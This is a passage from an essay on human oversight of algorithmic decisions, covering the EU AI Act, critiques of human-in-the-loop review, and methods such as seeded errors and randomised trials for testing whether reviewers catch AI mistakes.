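Green would therefore put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify in writing why it suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. This justification would then have to be open to public review through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. An agency with no evidence that its reviewers could catch errors couldn't cite their presence to justify the algorithm.

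The AI Act does only part of what Green proposes. It regulates accuracy, data and risk management as well as oversight, so a provider can't rely on human review alone. Article 27 also requires public bodies and some private deployers, including banks that use credit scoring, to assess the effects on people's rights before using a high-risk system. They must describe how they will carry out human oversight, but this falls well short of the evidence Green wants. The draft standard's section on testing for automation bias could bring providers closer to producing that evidence.

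### Replies to Green

Green would prohibit real use until there is evidence about oversight, but the best evidence comes from real use. Experiments and small pilots can provide some evidence beforehand, although reviewers may behave differently once the work is no longer new and their caseload has grown. Delay is also harmful if the tool would have improved on existing decisions. Agencies rarely have to prove that their current staff decide well, so requiring proof only for the new arrangement could keep a worse one in place.

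Green's public review is also designed for government. A bank or a private hospital has no obvious democratic body to approve its tools. A regulator could ask for the same evidence, but would need enough skilled staff to assess it.

Crootof, Kaminski and Price argue in *Humans in the Loop* (2023) that people in automated systems can have purposes other than correcting errors. Someone refused a benefit may want a person to hear her case and give reasons, even if the outcome stays the same. Green's test would have to measure whether the reviewer serves the purpose that the agency claims. Crootof, Kaminski and Price also warn, in a passage quoted by the EDPS, that combining people and machines can "foster the worst of both worlds", for instance when people slow down a fast algorithm and their biases make its results less consistent.

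Laux, who later co-wrote *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, accepts much of Green's evidence but draws a different conclusion in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (2023). Democracies limit officials' terms and powers, and let courts review what they do, because they don't assume that officials are competent and well-intentioned. Laux proposes treating human overseers with the same distrust. They should have to justify their decisions, serve for limited periods, decide collectively and have limited powers. Their work should be transparent, and others should be able to hold them to account, including in court.

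At the bank, this might mean that two officers separately review a sample of refusals, the pair changes every six months, and someone outside the lending team checks their reasons. The two-person rule for biometric matches already applies the first of these ideas. Such arrangements are more realistic than telling people to be careful because they don't depend on finding one exceptionally attentive reviewer.

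Laux derived his principles from democratic theory and didn't test them on people overseeing AI, and some could backfire. If the bank required officers to give reasons only when they overrode the score, it might discourage overrides, as the Polish system seems to have done. Requiring reasons for a random sample of all decisions, including those that follow the score, would avoid penalising disagreement. The bank would still need the kind of evidence Green asks for to know whether its officers were catching more errors.

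## How to test a framework against deployment experience

Green would require an agency to prove that its reviewers catch errors. Frameworks for organising those reviewers need evidence too, because a framework can explain every past failure without helping an organisation decide what to do next. To test one, researchers have to use it to predict which arrangements will fail, then compare the predictions with what happened.

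Gaube and colleagues haven't yet tested their template against deployment experience. They filled it in for four domains to see whether it was usable. They define effective oversight as oversight that makes harm less likely or less severe, but none of the four exercises measured harm.

Sterz and colleagues claim that a person oversees a system effectively if and only if she meets four conditions. This claim looks easier to test, because oversight that works without one of the conditions, or fails with all four in place, would contradict it. But they don't say how fully a person must meet each condition, so after any failure a defender can argue that the reviewer's knowledge or self-control fell short. The conditions could also be a definition of effectiveness, which no evidence could contradict. An organisation that wants fewer wrong decisions needs a more precise claim, such as "reviewers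 who can't see the original documents will catch fewer than half of the wrong outputs".

### Scoring past deployments

The cheapest method is retrospective coding. Researchers collect descriptions of past deployments, remove the outcomes, and ask people who don't know the cases to score each one against the framework's conditions. The researchers then derive a prediction for each deployment from the scores before looking up what happened.

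The collection of deployments has to include successes. Nearly all of the deployments that the EDPS describes went wrong, so predicting failure every time would almost always be right. Suppose researchers find 20 deployments, of which 12 failed. The framework predicts failure for 14, including 11 of the 12, so it is right about 16 of the 20, while someone who always predicts failure is right about 12. If 18 of the 20 had failed, always predicting failure would have been right about 18, and the framework could have beaten that by at most two.

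Successes are harder to find because people seldom investigate a system that works. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives some candidates, including people who took over when their autonomous car was getting into danger and users who spotted ChatGPT's factual errors. But these are types of incident, and a coder would need a description of a particular deployment. Allegheny County's screening tool and the TREWS sepsis alerts are much better documented, but researchers would first have to decide whether to count them as successes. Staff in Allegheny compensated for many faulty scores, yet nobody has shown that children ended up safer.

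The main flaw of retrospective coding is that coders can often tell how a case ended. Anyone who follows the subject will recognise Robodebt from a two-sentence description. The descriptions may also give the outcome away, since investigators in an official inquiry write about short staffing in detail if they think it caused the disaster. Researchers could avoid much of this by using only documents from before the launch, such as manuals and staffing plans. But those documents describe the working conditions the designers expected, and coders need to know the actual ones. Records from the first few months of use, before anyone knew the result, might be the best compromise.

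Two coders should score each case separately. If they disagree about whether Polish advisers had enough authority to change a profile, the framework doesn't yet yield a prediction about Poland.

### Using operating records

Deployers often have records of which outputs reviewers changed, how long each review took and what happened afterwards. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), a report on a 2025 research seminar, suggests measuring whether people detect and override wrong outputs, whether they follow the oversight procedure, and how results change over the long term.

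Records are most useful for comparisons within one organisation. If a framework correctly treats time as essential, the same caseworker should catch a larger share of errors on quiet days than on busy ones. This is a fairer test than comparing a well-staffed office with an overstretched one, because the two offices may differ in many other ways. It is still imperfect because busy days may bring different cases. For example, most of the complicated claims might arrive in the first week of the month.

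The main flaw in deployment records is that they rarely show which outputs were wrong. A benefits agency may learn of a wrongful refusal only if the claimant appeals, and a court can learn whether a defendant would reoffend on bail only if it grants bail (the selective-labels problem). Accidents sometimes supply the missing information. For example, a scoring fault in Allegheny County let researchers compare the scores staff saw with the correct ones. But such faults can't be planned, so a test can't rely on them.

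An agency can instead take a sample of finished cases and have an experienced person decide them again. The EDPS points out that this happens after the decisions have taken effect, and that a sample may miss errors that fall mainly on a small group. It recommends checking more of the high-risk and low-confidence cases. This helps to find errors, but it distorts the estimate of the overall error rate unless the agency corrects for it. If the agency checks half of its low-confidence cases and one in 100 of the others, it should count each low-confidence case in the sample as two cases and each of the others as 100.

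### Planting errors

Seeding errors lets testers know which outputs are wrong, because they planted the errors themselves. Airport security has long used this method for baggage screening. The EDPS describes Threat Image Projection, which adds realistic but fictional threats to X-ray images at unpredictable intervals. The screener has to respond as if the threat were real, and then learns at once whether she found it.

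Screeners therefore get practice as well as a test. That is good for security, but it means that a high catch rate measures how well people do when they meet planted threats all the time and hear about every miss. An organisation that ran such a test for a month and then stopped couldn't assume that its staff would stay as alert.

In *A human in the loop is not a control*, Neely (2026) proposes the same approach for AI. He tells executives who rely on human review to plant known errors, measure how many the reviewers catch, and set thresholds at which the system must hand cases over. Anthropic's experiment, which gave 1,053 testers one dangerous command each, is so far an unusually large example of such a test.

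The main flaw is that seeded errors may not resemble real ones. A tester can only plant mistakes she has thought of, and the worst mistakes may be ones that nobody expected. For example, a tester in Robodebt's early days might have planted typing errors in people's incomes. Officers could have caught every one without noticing that income averaging itself was wrong.

The number of errors matters too. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the mammogram experiment with 27 radiologists. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 80% and 20%. The review warns against applying these results directly to practice, partly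 because the AI system was simulated. Radiologists would probably stop trusting a real tool that was wrong in 30% of cases, while one that was wrong in 1% might make them even less watchful.

### Introducing a tool by lot

In a randomised introduction, chance decides which cases get the tool or the new arrangement. Researchers did this in Dane County, Wisconsin, where judges received an algorithm's pretrial recommendation in only some cases. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) found that the recommendations didn't make judges' decisions about cash bail more accurate.

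Random assignment gets around part of the selective-labels problem. The table shows invented results for two groups of 1,000 defendants.

| | Judge without the recommendation | Judge with the recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| No cash bail, no misconduct | 560 | 580 |
| No cash bail, misconduct | 140 | 140 |
| Cash bail | 300 | 280 |

Some of the people who had to pay cash bail would have behaved well without it, and nobody can know how many. But because chance formed the groups, each should contain about the same total number of people who would have behaved well. If that number is *N*, judges without the recommendation set unnecessary bail for *N* − 560 people and judges with it for *N* − 580:

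*(N − 560) − (N − 580) = 20*

The unknown number cancels out. The recommendation prevents 20 unnecessary bail decisions without changing the number of people who get no cash bail and then commit misconduct. In the real trial, any such improvement was too small to detect.

Comparing judges with the algorithm acting alone is harder, because the algorithm would have released some people whom the judges didn't. Ben-Michael and colleagues nevertheless found that the algorithm alone generally did worse than judges, whether or not the judges had its help. It also recommended unnecessary cash bail more often for non-white arrestees than for white ones. In the mid-Atlantic city, by contrast, about 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm. The two studies used different tools and measured different decisions, so both results may be right. Together they are a problem for any framework that would score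 the two courts alike because judges made the final decision in both.

Randomised trials can also be flawed, because the groups may influence each other. A judge who sees recommendations in half her cases may begin to apply the formula's reasoning to the other half, which would hide part of the recommendations' effect. Researchers can keep the groups apart by introducing a tool at whole sites, one after another, in random order. A hospital group might switch on a sepsis alert in one hospital each month and compare the hospitals that have it with those still waiting. But staggered introduction needs enough sites, and an outside event can affect them at different stages of the rollout. The jump in sepsis alerts at the start of the pandemic would have spoiled many such comparisons.

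The Dane County trial tested whether a tool helped, which isn't quite a test of an oversight framework. To test a framework, a trial would have to randomly assign some feature of the oversight, such as whether the judge gets five minutes or fifteen, and keep the tool the same.

### What experiments have found so far

A framework also has to do better than simple rules of thumb, and past experiments supply a good one. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were mainly in decision-making tasks. The combination tended to outperform both when people alone were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. In-Mind similarly reports that people working with AI rarely do better than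 the AI alone.

Someone who knows nothing about a reviewer's workload or authority can therefore predict that the reviewer and an AI system together won't outperform the better of the two alone, and will usually be right. A framework is useful if it can identify the cases where they do. Most of these experiments also took place outside ordinary working conditions, so they are better evidence of what people can do than of what they do when they have a caseload and a manager.

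#### Doctors and a failing heart-sound tool

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested a popular recommendation for improving oversight. They recruited 48 people whom they describe as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. Each participant listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified them as normal or abnormal with help from an AI system that participants believed was 96% accurate.

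The researchers made the system worse with each block of sounds. It was right on 90% of the first ten sounds, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none in the last block. In that block, the sound and the picture also came from different recordings, which gave participants another sign that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's answer first. The others had to answer before seeing it, and could then revise their answer. This technique, called cognitive forcing, is meant to make people think for themselves, and the researchers predicted before the experiment that it would help them catch the AI's mistakes.

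Cognitive forcing, which here meant answering before seeing the AI's answer, didn't help. Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the last block, those who answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer immediately. With only 24 people in each group, that difference is imprecise, so the result doesn't show that cognitive forcing does harm. But a result like this should count against a framework that recommends the technique for every review.

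Participants who answered before seeing the AI's answer gave initial answers that were about equally accurate in all four blocks, so their ability hadn't declined. They were replacing correct answers with the AI's wrong ones. Their confidence in their own answers fell sooner than their trust in the system. Afterwards, only six of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when the researchers asked directly.

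The trial also shows why a framework has to define success in advance. Schlicker and colleagues offer two possible standards. The first is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the second is that they do no worse than the person alone. Participants failed the first standard in the first block, when they overturned between 10% and 21% of the AI's correct answers. In the other three blocks they met the first standard but failed the second, because they did better than the AI but worse than they had done without it. The first standard was almost meaningless in the last block, where the AI was always wrong and even tossing a coin would have produced better results.

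The study lists several limits. Participants worked in a quiet laboratory, judged a single sound with little information about the patient, and saw the system's performance decline much faster than it would in most hospitals. Slower deterioration might be harder to notice, but a doctor would also have the patient in front of her.

#### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran the experiment with 1,400 professionals that the EDPS cites. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the full design. The researchers first had 528 people in Italy and Germany play the applicants. These participants added up numbers for five minutes, as a test of work performance, and then decided how much of a loan to repay.

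The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI system. The "generic" system used gender and nationality, and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The "fair" system ignored both characteristics. The researchers then asked 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking to choose between two applicants 12 times, and paid them according to how well one of the applicants they chose had done. They randomly assigned 477 participants to the generic system, 474 to the fair one and 460 to no AI.

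EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) reports that the professionals were "just as likely to follow advice" from the generic system as from the fair one, but they didn't follow either closely. Even when the system clearly preferred one applicant, they chose that person only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned significantly more by always following its advice.

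The recommendations still affected who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals tended to favour women. With the fair system this tendency disappeared, and with the generic one they favoured men. Comparing only the two AI systems wouldn't have revealed the professionals' original preference, so a test needs a group that works without the tool.

The professionals met the condition of power, one of the four, because they could choose either applicant. Those with the generic system also had at least some of the knowledge they needed, because the researchers had told them that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The researchers had asked the professionals beforehand which kinds of applicant they preferred. These preferences influenced their choices, but by about the same amount whichever system they used. This is mild evidence that good intentions alone don't protect a reviewer from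 a biased recommendation, although a preference stated in a questionnaire is a rough measure of intention.

The finding that staff put their company's interests ahead of fairness has weaker support than the other findings. It comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers from the larger experiment, which didn't test it.

### A test plan for a benefits agency

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI system to decide claims, and a caseworker must approve each decision before it takes effect. Researchers want to test the idea, common to several frameworks, that reviewers need easy access to the relevant information. The agency has 20 caseworkers, who each review 100 claims in a 400-minute day, spending four minutes on each.

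The caseworkers are randomly assigned to two groups of ten. One group sees the claimant's documents next to the system's decision, and the other has to open them in a separate program. Everyone has the same four-minute limit and the same powers, so how they access the documents is the only planned difference. After ten working days the groups swap, so each caseworker works both ways and a few very good caseworkers can't determine the result.

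The agency plants one wrong decision in every 100, or about one a day for each caseworker. After 20 working days, each arrangement has had 20,000 reviews and 200 seeded errors. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors under one arrangement, the usual 95% margin is:

*1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 200) ≈ 0.07*

The true catch rate is then probably between 53% and 67%. This range treats the 200 errors as independent, but each caseworker sees about ten of them and some caseworkers are better than others, so the margin for the agency's staff in general would be somewhat wider. Halving the margin would take four times as many errors, which would require 80,000 reviews.

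The researchers write down two predictions before they start. The first is that reviewers with the documents beside the decision will catch at least 20 percentage points more of the seeded errors than reviewers without them. The second is that reviewers with the documents will catch at least half of the seeded errors. No framework supplies these figures, so the researchers should ask supporters of the framework being tested to agree to them in advance. Otherwise the supporters can reject the test after they see the result.

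The difference between two arrangements has a margin of about 10 points, which leads to these readings:

| Caught with documents beside the decision | Caught with documents elsewhere | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 35% | Fits both predictions |
| 60% | 47% | Unclear; the true difference could be 3 points or 23 |
| 60% | 55% | Counts against the framework; the true difference is probably below 15 points |
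| 25% | 5% | Documents help, but reviewers who have them still miss most errors |

The third row would count against the framework because something it treats as essential made little difference. The last row is harder to interpret because a supporter could argue, perhaps rightly, that the reviewers still lacked something else, such as time. But the supporter should then have to name the missing condition and predict the result of another test with it in place. If each failure leads only to a new explanation, the agency can't learn anything useful from the framework.

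Reviewers can overturn correct decisions as well as catch errors, so the test should measure both. To find out how often they overturn correct decisions, an organisation could ask an experienced colleague to decide a random sample of ordinary claims again, with plenty of time and without seeing what the system or the first reviewer decided.

The plan may make errors more common than they are in normal work. If the system normally gets one claim in 1,000 wrong, seeding one error in every 100 claims makes errors about 11 times as frequent. People tend to miss rare things more often, so the test would probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors. Seeding one error in 1,000 would be more realistic, but the test would then take 200 working days instead of 20 to reach 200 errors under each arrangement, and the software or the staff might change in that time.

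### Reviewers who know about the test

Staff will probably find out about seeded errors, and if their employer had tried to keep them secret, the discovery would damage trust. The agency can tell caseworkers that some claims are tests without saying which. Caseworkers may then read more carefully.

When reviewers know about the test, the agency can learn more from a poor result than from a good one, because good performance may last only as long as the testing does. If reviewers still miss most of the errors, they probably miss at least as many on an ordinary day. Neely makes a similar argument from the heart-sound trial. He doesn't expect a claims assessor who approves an agent's work fifty times a day to do better than physicians who knew they were in an experiment. The comparison is imperfect because the physicians had no real patient to protect, but it is a reasonable warning.

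The agency can use its own records to see how large this effect is. If the average review takes three minutes in the month before the announcement and four minutes afterwards, the catch rate reflects the more careful reviewing that followed the announcement.

Caseworkers may also learn to recognise the planted claims. If they all have invented names in the same style, someone will notice and tell the others. Altered copies of old claims are harder to spot, as long as the agency removes details that could identify the original claimants. Managers should keep the results out of individual appraisals. A caseworker who could lose a bonus for missing one planted error has a reason to query everything that looks slightly odd, which would make genuine claimants wait longer.

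### Preventing harm from seeded errors

A seeded error that gets through review must not affect anyone. In the agency's plan, the software has to hold back every planted claim after the review, so that no letter goes out and no payment stops. It is safest to plant claims for fictitious people. If the agency changed a real claimant's record for the test and the safeguard failed, it would cause the kind of harm it wanted to measure.

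The test also takes up staff time. The 400 planted claims take 1,600 minutes to review, or four working days for one caseworker. An agency can spare that time, but a hospital may not be able to. A nurse who responds to a false sepsis alert may leave a patient who needs her. Hospitals might do better to plant errors in recorded cases, as the mammogram and heart-sound experiments did, though people may behave differently on a real ward.

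A test can also uncover a danger the agency must deal with. If reviewers catch only 5% of errors in the first week, three more weeks of testing would give a more precise figure while real mistakes went through. The plan should therefore state in advance how bad a result must be to stop the test.

### Access to deployers' data

Outside researchers can't run any of these tests without a deployer's help. Allegheny County let researchers study its staff and its mistakes, but most organisations have little to gain from doing the same. A poor result could embarrass them or help someone suing them, and the records often contain private information about the people affected by their decisions. The AI Act's duty to keep a system's logs doesn't in itself give researchers a right to see them.

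Seeded errors reduce the privacy problem. Researchers would need to know which arrangement each caseworker used, whether she caught the planted error and how long she took, but nothing about a real claimant. The data would still concern identifiable employees, so the agency should replace their names with codes before anyone else sees it.

A legal duty to test human oversight would change deployers' incentives and could produce results from ordinary organisations as well as from the few that volunteer. Walter (2023) argues that organisations should use human monitors only where evidence shows that the monitors prevent harm in the particular case, and The Parliament Magazine published a similar argument for making tests of human oversight compulsory. A duty to test might also encourage easy tests with obvious planted errors, unless a regulator or another outside body chose the errors.

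Until such a duty exists, researchers depend on voluntary agreements with agencies. If an agency can decide whether to publish after it has seen the results, the public will hear mostly about the reviewers who did well. Researchers should therefore register their predictions and get the agency's consent to publication before seeding the first error.
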